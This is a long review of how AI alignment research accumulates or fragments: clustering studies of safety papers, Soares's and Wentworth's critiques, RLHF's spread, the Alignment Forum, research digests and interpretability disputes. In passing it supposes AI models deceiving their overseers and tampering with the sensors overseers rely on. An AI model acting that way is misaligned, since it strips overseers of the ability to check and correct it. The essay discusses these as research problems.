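Writing about AI risk itself formed a separate, ninth cluster of 1,268 papers. Its most-cited works include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that tried to turn worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. So the people who wrote about why AI might be dangerous seem to have drawn on a different literature from most of the people working on relevant techniques. That isn't very surprising, because much of the technical work had other motives. For instance, Toner and Acharya thought that a lot of the reward-learning research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users.

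The map predates most research on today's language models. Toner and Acharya also don't report how many citations cross from one cluster to another, which a test of fragmentation would need. Nor are the cluster boundaries fixed, since CSET updated the map before the report came out and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

### Different words and different venues

Two groups may fail to find each other's work because they use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". A system may count as aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intended, if it avoids worsening harmful trends in society, or if it doesn't steer the world towards outcomes people don't want, such as a takeover. They argue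 that progress in one sense can be a setback in another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is better aligned in the first sense, but someone worried about takeover may object that it has also become better at deceiving its overseers.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) found similar confusion in language-processing research. Annotators used the titles and abstracts of 281 alignment papers to try to label what a model was meant to be aligned to in each. The most common label was "underspecified". The annotators also reported that papers used key terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" in quite different senses. Dönmez and Falenska conclude that this lack of precision limits cumulative progress. Some of the papers may define their terms in the main text, but a newcomer deciding what to read will usually see only the abstract.

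Safety papers make up a similar share of the papers at ethics conferences and at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers made up 3.7% of the 1,708 papers at the three ethics conferences and 3.1% of those at the other seven. The paper concludes that safety research barely enters the ethics venues, because only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared there. But those venues publish few papers overall, and given the similar shares, safety researchers don't visibly avoid them. Ethics research does concentrate in its own venues, which published about a third of it.

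The difference in vocabulary is larger. Silva and Oduro found that only 8.8% of safety papers use any ethics vocabulary. Safety abstracts tend to use words for what a model does ("attacks", "jailbreak"), while ethics abstracts use words for who is affected ("groups", "bias"). Part of this difference comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which place most work on social bias in the ethics class.

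The gap between conferences and everything else probably matters more to alignment. Among the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference classification, four subjects account for 73%: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures. Other subjects hardly appear:

| Subject | Papers out of 2,328 |
|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
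| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
| Control | 9 |
| Model organisms | 5 |

Silva and Oduro's figures are similar, with two papers on control and three on model organisms. The two counts aren't fully independent, since both relied on models from the DeepSeek family. Both gave each paper a single main subject, so some control research is probably listed under monitoring, which has 53 papers in the 2026 classification. But even if all 53 were counted as control research, control would still make up less than 3% of the total.

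Much of the missing work is on the Alignment Forum and in preprints. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, the largest cluster was "alignment foundations", with 988 articles. They noticed that such theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. Someone who followed only the conferences would have missed most of what was then the largest part of the field.

However, Kirchner and colleagues' five clusters are not evidence of five separate communities. Their method produces as many clusters as the user asks for, and their map shows no clear break between the Forum posts and the arXiv papers. Clusters based on words also may not match patterns of citation. *Multiplex coupling* reports that the two kinds of grouping matched only weakly in cardiovascular research.

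### Who shares a background

People who train or work at the same organisations pick up the same reading lists, jargon and unwritten knowledge of what others have already tried. A shrinking share of the safety papers at the conferences comes from people with this shared background. Only 16% of the 2026 papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Across all years, about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had one, so the share before 2026 must have been about a third.

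Authorship and funding are fairly concentrated in a few organisations. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. The training programme MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten.

If most authors now come from elsewhere, a writer can no longer assume that readers know the Forum's older arguments. More people may repeat work that exists only in a Forum post. Newcomers may also question assumptions that insiders have stopped noticing, and they have less reason to protect earlier results. Affiliations can't show which effect is larger, because a student with no link to a safety organisation may read the Forum every day while an employee of a large AI company may never open it.

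### Specialisation or repeated work

Whether a division does harm depends on whether the groups need each other's results. Many subjects in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data have little to do with each other. Safety researchers study collusion between AI agents and ways outsiders could tamper with an agent's reward signal, while ethics researchers study how software manages employees and whether people can appeal automated decisions. Reading each other's papers on these subjects would take both groups a lot of time for little gain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think merging the two communities may be undesirable, since separate groups can pursue independent ideas that a forced synthesis would dilute.

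The risk of repeated work is highest where both groups study the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found such overlap in several areas, including how to explain a model's decisions, how to learn what people value, and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They warn that researchers in one field may rediscover concepts that the other already has, but they don't count how often this happens. Nobody else seems to have counted it in alignment either, so claims that the field constantly reinvents its own ideas rest mostly on anecdote. There is also anecdotal evidence that connecting separate literatures helps. One reader of *Alignment gaps*, a forum post that connects alignment topics to academic research, commented that it had led them to interesting papers they hadn't known about.

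Repetition can be useful. If two groups independently reach the same result, that is some evidence that the result is right, much like a replication. But the field benefits only if somebody notices that the two results match, or that they conflict.

A more serious problem arises when one group finds a fault in another group's methods and the other group doesn't learn of it. Silva and Oduro point to papers that found that toxicity filters, alignment training and methods for "detoxifying" language models harmed some of the people they affected, especially speakers of African American English. These results bear directly on whether the methods work, but the papers present them as ethics research. Several of the papers appeared at major conferences such as AAAI and ACL, so safety researchers had easy access to them. It is unknown whether many safety researchers read or cited them, but a citation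 study could find out.

Jha and colleagues would accept more separation in peer review. They propose that conferences set up different pools of reviewers for different conceptions of alignment, so that reviewers understand the danger a paper is meant to address. This would probably make reviews better informed, but fewer reviewers would see work from outside their own group, and reviewing is one of the few times researchers have to read a paper they didn't choose.

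## The view that alignment is too young to accumulate

Some researchers would expect so young a field to have a literature this divided, and doubt that organising the papers better would help much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered the theory of alignment, argued along these lines in his 2023 post *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*. By "stack" he meant that four times as many highly skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

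### Soares's argument

The argument has four steps:

- The space of possible approaches to alignment is vast.
- Most people can't make research progress without an intuition about where to look, and few people have one that points towards a plausible solution.
- Those few are scattered so thinly across the space that each new arrival's intuition usually leads somewhere new.
- A talented newcomer therefore starts another project instead of speeding up an existing one, and adding people barely shortens the time to a solution.

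Soares's evidence is mostly personal observation. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF. He thought that John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy had each added a new direction without speeding up the others, and that collaborators and support staff might make one such person about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed. This is a small sample, and he gives no details of the attempts. One commenter pointed out that a good AI researcher should expect to fail many times at managing teams, so the failures are weak evidence about whether research leaders can be coordinated.

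Soares illustrates the problem with a toy model. Suppose every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, no matter how many others join later. He admits the model is crude. In reality, some approaches take less time than others, so extra people save some time, though perhaps not much.

He considers the pattern both healthy and worrying. He thinks fields often begin with individuals like Newton or Einstein going off in their own directions, and later generations follow whoever found something good. He worries that this process takes many years and that hiring more people can't speed it up.

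The toy model's conclusion depends heavily on fixing the length of each path at 30 years. One commenter suggested treating the length as random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success every month. Ten independent researchers then have ten times the chance of a success each month, and the expected wait falls to 30 / 10 = 3 years. Another commenter noted that Soares would still be partly right if every path needs some minimum time. The last row of this table gives an invented example, with a minimum of 20 years and a random wait averaging ten more.

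| Length of each path | Expected years to first solution, 1 researcher | 4 researchers | 10 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years (Soares) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random, averaging 30 years | 30 | 7.5 | 3 |
| At least 20 years, plus a random wait averaging 10 | 30 | 22.5 | 21 |

The middle row is too optimistic because it assumes that someone who has worked on a problem for 20 years is no closer to solving it than a beginner. The last row seems more realistic, and it mostly supports Soares.

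However, all three rows assume that every approach eventually works. Several commenters thought that most approaches probably lead nowhere. If each has a 5% chance of success, ten researchers trying different approaches have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Adding people would then be very valuable even if it saved no time.

Searching in parallel doesn't make a field cumulative, though, because in every version of the model researchers could work for decades without reading each other's work. So these replies weaken Soares's pessimism about adding people, but they don't show that alignment researchers build on each other's results. A different reply comes closer to showing this. A newcomer who reads what earlier researchers tried can understand the structure of the problem much sooner than they did, and can plan a more direct route even if she rejects all of their approaches.

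### Youth or bad habits

Another commenter agreed that the nature of the problem explains most of why alignment research hasn't accumulated, but also partly blamed the culture of the forums. Readers there reward a new formulation of an idea more than a careful extension of someone else's, and few researchers enjoy writing literature reviews. Academic reviewers, by contrast, tend to reject a paper that reinvents a known concept, even if the new version is slightly more elegant. The commenter thought people on the forums could have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

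The "several years" is a guess, and reviewers can only require links to work they know about. But the reply matters because, if researchers reinvent ideas for the status it brings them, the field could change the incentives now without waiting for a shared theory.

A third commenter thought waiting was unavoidable. In this commenter's view, the founders of a field win over young researchers, who spend years adding details to the founders' ideas. Serious criticism takes 20 to 30 years to develop, and the field needs 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and concluded that it had at least 25 to 35 years to go, although subtracting its age from the time needed to mature gives 15 to 30. The commenter knew of no field that had sped up this process, but offered no data on how long other fields took.

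This account is meant to support Soares, but in it talented newcomers follow the founders too closely, while in Soares's version they refuse to follow them. The account also seems to require more agreement than a field needs. Physicists have built on quantum mechanics for about a century while still disagreeing about how to interpret it, and Kuhn's electricians did the same with Franklin's work.

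### Wentworth's postmortem

Wentworth, one of the researchers on Soares's list, had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm and then advance much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls that hope "basically dead". He thinks a paradigm has partly formed, but around the wrong problems. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

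He offers two explanations. In the first, two new researchers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses the hard problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small results, which encourage him and keep his funders paying. Funders can measure Bob's output much more easily than its effect on humanity's survival, and over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

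The second explanation is psychological. Carol starts on Alice's problem and realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Later she finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs, which he thinks attract students who lack the technical knowledge to see how to approach the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

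Wentworth assumes that most research is under the streetlight and links to other posts for the arguments, so his explanations persuade only readers who already share that assumption. Some of his facts also seem to be wrong. A commenter on his post with access to figures from MATS, the training programme, reported that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that roughly half of those accepted were working professionals.

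A stronger objection in that discussion is that theorists don't agree on what the hard problems are. The lists that Wentworth links to differ, and Christiano published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most of these people must be wrong about something important, so a researcher who persists with what they believe is a hard problem may spend years on one that doesn't matter. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting, and pointed to the many prominent agendas of 2018 that have made little progress since.

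Another critic compared Wentworth to the researchers who dismissed early language models as shallow pattern-matching. That work looked like a distraction from real intelligence but led to much more capable systems, which few people could foresee at the time. The critic thought interpretability might be in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed, replying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability is the biggest subject among the safety papers at the main conferences.

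### Training from human feedback

RLHF is probably the clearest case of alignment research that other people built on. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that researchers first used the method to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This result may overstate InstructGPT's advantage, since OpenAI had trained it to please such raters.

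The method then spread:

- OpenAI used InstructGPT's techniques in ChatGPT, along with much of the code from WebGPT, an earlier model that could browse the internet.
- Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo considers it important for the later Gemini models.
- Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF, and later developed a version in which AI systems provide the feedback instead of people.

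Three competing companies reused and modified the same method within a few years, mostly before Soares wrote his post, so alignment was evidently not too young for this line of work to accumulate.

Ngo doesn't regard RLHF as a success for alignment, however. He thinks someone who only wanted more capable models would have done almost the same work. Christiano and others had justified RLHF as a first step towards overseeing systems whose work people can't easily check, and Ngo thinks the next step never really came. Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, because training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. Ngo criticizes the whole strategy and may overstate how much RLHF contributed to AI progress. But he and Christiano disagree about the method's effects, which gives no reason to doubt that others reused it.

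So a line of research can pass the reuse test without bringing anyone closer to the goal. Soares could also reply that RLHF is not a counterexample, because he was writing about people with a vision for solving alignment and explicitly excluded incremental work.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, the theoretical programme that MIRI promoted, fits his description better. The evidence of what it achieved is thin and consists mostly of participants' opinions. In the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, an earlier post by Ngo, one early contributor writes that the theory has little connection to the AI systems companies are developing now, and calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics. The same person supplied the main result for a paper on how programs can cooperate by proving facts about each other. Theorists therefore sometimes built on each other's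 work, but their results seem to have found little use outside the theory.

Another commenter suspects that intelligence is too complicated for a theory as neat as those in physics. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, since a subject often looks messy until somebody understands it. This reply is a fair warning against giving up early, but one could use it to defend any unproductive theory.

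There are also possible explanations other than the field's youth. For a time, MIRI kept its research private by default because it feared speeding up AI development. Ngo praises this as a sacrifice, but outsiders can't build on results they never see. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a researcher whom MIRI once supported says the institute engaged too little with earlier research and was something of an echo chamber. Very few people ever worked on the theory, so it had less chance to develop than RLHF did.

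### How much of the field the argument covers

Soares's argument applies best to people who start new research programmes, most of which are theoretical. Since 2023 the literature has grown mainly through work that builds on established methods, such as interpretability and alignment training, while agent foundations work hardly appears at the main conferences. The argument therefore describes most alignment researchers less well than it did when he made it.

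The growth does not refute his claim about the time to a solution, because a count of papers can't show whether the field is any closer to one. Whether it is closer depends on whether alignment needs fundamentally new ideas. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects it won't, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions instead of sophisticated theory. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* considers humanity's prospects quite dim without a "science of artificial minds", and expects the fastest route to powerful AI to reveal little about how such systems work. If the second view is right, a large and well-organised empirical literature could still lack the understanding of artificial minds that alignment most needs.

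If this view is right, better libraries would help little until researchers shared methods. A reviewer could describe five theoretical programmes that share neither terms nor tests, but could not say which had made the most progress. A funder who accepted the argument would do better to look for people with new approaches and support them through years without results.

Even so, Soares's post gives theorists a reason to keep records. He suggests that the workable paths may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones, and those people need some way to find the failures. In Wentworth's story, Alice learns much about why her problem is hard, but nothing suggests that she writes it down before she leaves. One commenter recalls that cognitive neuroscientists took a long time to discover how much effort they had wasted repeating studies that had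 already failed but were never reported.

Theorists may also be duplicating each other's work without noticing. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and Ngo describes the three proposals as "maybe-probably-equivalent". If they were equivalent, the three researchers were working in the same direction, and a careful comparison might have let them combine their efforts.

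## The view that open forums and volunteer digests are enough

Supporters of open forums would say that comparing the proposals of Christiano, Irving and Leike requires no new institution. Anyone can post a comparison, the three researchers can correct it in the comments within days, and a newsletter can circulate it to everyone else. Alignment researchers have worked more or less this way since 2018, so the approach has a track record. The forum has lasted, but the two best-known digests stopped in 2022.

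### Why the founders chose a forum

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site for theorists. It opened for testing in July 2018 and launched fully that October. In a statement of purpose reproduced by the EA Forum (2020), the founders said they wanted to coordinate many researchers from different organisations with very different approaches. Twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

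A journal usually sends a paper to two or three referees, who may take months, and readers seldom see their reports. On a forum, any reader can object as soon as a post appears, the author can reply or correct the post, and later readers see the whole exchange. Speed matters a lot to people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article by Celia Ford in Transformer, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

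Authors can also explain things in a post that they leave out of a paper. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the field's output every year, noticed this with a 2021 paper on imitation learning. The Forum post made clear that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, meaning models that come to pursue goals of their own during training. The paper never used the term, perhaps because of its reviewers, and Larks thought this made the paper's significance much harder to see.

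Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, also said that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. But *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* said that researchers also had needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The founders tried to satisfy both groups by giving the site two layers. Only 50 to 100 members could post directly, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, a larger discussion site run by the same team, where anyone could comment. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum.

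By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Forum, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, in which the site's team hoped it would serve as the "archive and library of the field". There were still only 50 to 100 full members, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to become one. Outsiders could by then submit posts to the Forum, and the team promised them a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. That is far quicker than a journal, but a rejected author won't learn much from one sentence.

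### How the forum keeps track of old posts

Several tools are meant to stop good posts from disappearing. Readers' votes, called karma, push some posts up the page. Comments stay attached to the post they criticise. Many posts have a list of backlinks, the later posts that link to them, so a reader who finds an old idea can find later discussion of it. Topic pages collect posts on the same subject.

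Topic pages and reading lists only help if somebody updates them. In a comment on *Welcome & FAQ!*, a reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 describes starting at the top of its list of four introductory series. The first, on the theory of agents, was a confusing introduction, and the reader didn't realise there was anything important to read outside the four. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. A member of the team agreed that it needed updating and offered to use whatever paragraph someone sent in. This is only one newcomer's experience, but the page was the Forum's own advice on how to get started.

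A more basic weakness is that votes and comments both favour controversy, as LessWrong's team acknowledged in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, which introduced a yearly review of old posts. The team wrote that more rigorous posts tend to get fewer comments, because they leave less to criticise or because criticising them takes more work, and that people often forget a post once it leaves the front page. The team wanted something closer to physics, where important results move from journals into textbooks.

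Each review covers a single year's posts and starts near the end of the following year, when the posts are roughly one to two years old. As LessWrong describes the current process, it has three phases:

- For two weeks, members cast preliminary votes. A post needs two to continue.
- For about a month, members write reviews. They might explain how they have used a post, whether they still think it is right, or what misunderstandings it caused.
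- Posts with at least one review go to a final vote.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so strongly backing a few favourites uses up points quickly. For the first review, the team also offered $2,000 in prizes for authors and up to $2,000 for reviewers, and planned to print the best posts as a book.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* shows how far the process reaches:

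| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive final vote | 196 | 4.1% |
| Chosen for the year's best | 50 | 1.0% |

These figures cover all of LessWrong, and alignment is only one of its subjects. Most posts probably don't deserve a second look, so a low share is not a failure in itself. But only 94 people wrote reviews, and the number of posts has more than tripled from the 1,500 considered in the first review.

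Reviewers also have a reason to keep quiet about weak posts. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024's posts, noticed that a post's first review gets it into the final vote. Another commenter wanted a separate search for posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false. A third replied that the existing review already reveals these, because anyone can compare a post's original votes with its later result. Critical reviews that get enough votes also appear next to the winning posts, so people browsing the best posts see John Wentworth's objection alongside a leading post on AI control. This is an advantage over journals, where a reader can easily find a paper without finding the reply to it.

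The closest scrutiny goes to posts that are already popular. The organisers extended the discussion phase for the 2024 posts, hoping for more in-depth reviews, especially critical ones, and asked for them mainly on posts near the top of the ranking (*Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*). That seems a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since a mistake in a widely read post does more damage. But the rigorous, little-discussed posts that the review was partly meant to rescue still depend on someone remembering them.

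Many posts are also hard to review. A commenter on *Please Critique Things for the Review* says that a typical LessWrong essay states one or two big ideas and devotes the rest to explaining them. A reviewer who can't examine the evidence has to accept the theory or attack all of it, and commenters usually did so when the post first appeared. The commenter who made this point had never gained recognition from commenting, while a single post had led to introductions to about 50 people.

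Experimental posts are easier to check because someone can rerun the experiment. However, *Are we full of bullshit?* expresses doubt about how much even replicable machine-learning experiments reveal about the questions that motivate them, such as whether AI will kill everyone. Its author works on LessWrong and is one of the team members more sceptical of the review.

### Digests made by hand

Even a well-organised forum leaves researchers with too much to read, and for several years a few people summarised new work for them. The best-known digest was the *Alignment Newsletter*. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wrote it for colleagues for a little under two months before making it public in April 2018. Most issues summarised a week's papers and posts and added an opinion on each. Shah also kept every summary in a public spreadsheet,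 which he considered the real product. Researchers could look up an unfamiliar paper there and decide whether to read it.

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) estimated that each issue took him 15 to 20 hours and the first year took 700 to 800, or about 19 full working weeks, although he would have done roughly half of that reading anyway. He already expected to fall behind, partly because the new Forum had produced so much more to cover. He also didn't know how much good the newsletter did. It had 889 subscribers, several times the number of people he thought worked in AI safety, but comments on its content came only about every three or four weeks. One reader told him that without it they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new work.

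Shah tried adding people. By September 2019, the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and someone else had taken over publishing it (CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019)). This worked for a while, and the newsletter, which had slipped to fortnightly that summer, became weekly again. But in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah reported that over half of his nine contributors no longer wrote summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally. He didn't regard this as a failure, because he could have recruited more people and chose not to. His own views had settled, and he now covered fewer articles at greater length, choosing them partly for how well they fitted his understanding of alignment. He warned readers that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field.

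The most recent episode of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the newsletter's audio edition, covers issue 173 and dates from 21 July 2022. In the previous issue, he apologised for a long gap and said he was busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter.

Larks's yearly reviews ended at about the same time. The six reviews, from 2016 to 2021, compared each safety organisation's output with its budget to help donors decide where to give. Larks summarised and judged individual papers but could cover only a sample of the work from large academic groups such as CHAI. In the last review, Larks also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered, because Larks had so many conflicts and could not disclose them all. By the end of August 2022, Larks had given up the series and invited someone else to continue it, as recorded in *Larks's Shortform*. Larks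 later recalled that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The posts received many votes, but so did posts that took much less effort.

In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a third project, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which tried to list the literature instead of summarising it. Such a list goes out of date quickly, as Kirchner and colleagues found when they based their first count on it two years later.

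Others tried to fill the gaps. The backlinks under Shah's first retrospective include an October 2022 announcement of a new alignment newsletter, three months after issue 173. Gavin later mapped the field again in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* because the existing maps were mostly too old. So volunteers do replace each other to some extent, but with gaps, and each brings a different format and a different view of what matters.

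The two digests also stopped before most of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences. One person with several helpers could not comfortably keep up with the literature of 2021, so volunteers now could probably cover only a much smaller share of today's literature.

A digest with a single editor also makes it easier for mistakes to spread. Shah worried about information cascades, in which many people believe something because everyone else seems to, when they all read it in the same place. He thought the risk was small, but to reduce it and to avoid alienating people, he left strong criticism out of the public newsletter and put it in a private edition for his CHAI colleagues. He had good reason to be careful, since he expected that about nine times out of ten he would think better of a paper after talking to its authors. But leaving out this criticism meant that the field's most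 widely read digest did little to help readers identify wrong results.

### Research debt

In 2017, Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, and Shan Carter coined the term *research debt* for the extra work that badly explained results create for every later reader. An author may save a week by publishing a confusing paper, but each reader then has to work out what it means. They wanted researchers to treat clear explanation, which they called distillation, as a serious contribution that deserves time, recognition and pay.

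The case for paying people to write explanations depends mostly on the number of readers. Suppose a confusing paper takes five hours to understand, a clear explanation would take two, and writing the explanation takes 100. With 200 readers, the explanation saves 600 hours and is clearly worth writing, but with 20 it saves only 60, less than it took to write. However, a paper may have only 20 readers because it is hard to follow, and a good explanation might bring in many more.

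Individual researchers have little reason to do this work even when it would benefit the field. It mostly helps strangers, who seldom thank them, as Shah and Larks both found. Early users of the Forum also preferred new research. When the founders asked 34 of them how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5 and clearer explanations of earlier work scored 3.7. A score of 3.7 still meant they wanted an explanation more than once a month, so there was an audience for them.

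Explaining papers in depth also makes it harder to cover many of them. Shah distinguished summaries that help readers decide whether to read a paper from summaries that explain its main insights well enough to replace it. He moved towards the second kind, which reduces research debt, and this is partly why his summaries grew longer. Readers seem to have relied on them, since the number of people opening each issue rose from about 450 to 950 between 2019 and 2021, while the number clicking through to any of the originals stayed at around 100.

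Money might have kept these projects going longer. In 2019, a commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, paid by a grant or subscribers. When Larks stopped, one reader of the announcement proposed hiring a research assistant, and someone from the funding platform Manifund later offered to pay for past or new reports. These suggestions seem reasonable, and the field has much more money now. But an organisation with a paid editor and a steady budget is no longer a volunteer digest, so people who support this solution would be conceding that openness and goodwill were not enough.

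### The charge of insularity

Forum posts get most of their scrutiny from people who share many of the author's assumptions. Ford argues in Transformer that AI safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, and that it exposes their ideas to too little outside criticism. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, depend on the same few funders and know each other socially. Transformer is not a hostile outsider, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's largest funders.

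Ford reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and therefore rediscover existing methods. She also cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI systems with studies of ape language about 50 years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted a result over-interpreted what they saw. It raises the concern that a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expect very powerful AI soon, writes most of the work on scheming.

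David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in academic venues. They tend to reply that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they are too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because a researcher can't know in advance which stranger will spot the flaw in an argument. Two problems also keep academics, the critics the Forum most needs, from taking part. Krueger thinks that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss the people who write there. Universities also hire and promote largely on published papers, so an academic gains little from posting a good idea on the Forum.

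Several readers of Transformer replied to Ford. One thought most of her criticism was a few years out of date. Safety programmes used to recruit mainly from a few online communities, but now advertise widely, and the research takes place in companies, government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities. This reader also doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Another reader pointed to a £15 million grant programme from the UK's AI Security Institute, which attracted about twice as many worthwhile projects as it could fund.

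The same reader wrote, without giving figures, that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. The claim is plausible, because MATS led more of the safety papers in the 2026 conference classification than any other organisation. The reader added that fellows who don't publish there work on subjects academics find uninteresting. If so, work on those subjects gets little outside scrutiny, which was part of Ford's complaint.

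The classification also supports the replies because most of its safety papers come from outside the dedicated safety organisations, which makes the literature as a whole much less insular than the community Ford describes. But these replies are a better defence of alignment researchers than of the view that forums are enough. Fellows who publish at conferences get reviews from strangers by going outside the forum system. Theorists and others whose work seldom appears at the main conferences still depend heavily on whoever chooses to comment, and some researchers have now founded a journal to review such work more reliably.

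## The view that the field needs journals and shared standards of evidence

Peer-reviewed papers can still leave readers unsure what to believe. The conference ICML accepted two interpretability papers, one in 2023 and one in 2024, that gave incompatible explanations of the same small neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case to argue that interpretability researchers need an agreed way of checking each other's claims.

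### Two explanations of the same network

The network's task was to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of items. Suppose five people sit in numbered seats and change places twice. Given the two rearrangements, the network has to predict who ends up where. There are 120 ways to rearrange five people, so only 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions are possible, and researchers can try every one.

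Mathematicians can write each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found traces of such matrices in the network. They concluded that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer.

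Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number. They argued that each neuron sorts rearrangements into classes, which mathematicians call cosets. In simplified form, one neuron might detect whether the person in seat 5 ends up in seat 1, by adding two numbers:

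- The first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves that person to seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the person it moves into seat 1 comes from seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The numbers cancel only if the two seats match, which means the person ends up in seat 1. With a detector for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final seat, the network can compute the whole arrangement.

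Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two accounts. The matrices are present, and they matter because of how they permute a small set of points, much as rotating a tetrahedron permutes its corners. All the rearrangements that move a given corner to the same place form a coset, and they all produce the same number in a neuron.

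This account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. Wu and colleagues showed that the common kind needs a set of only five points, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs ten points and 100 neurons.

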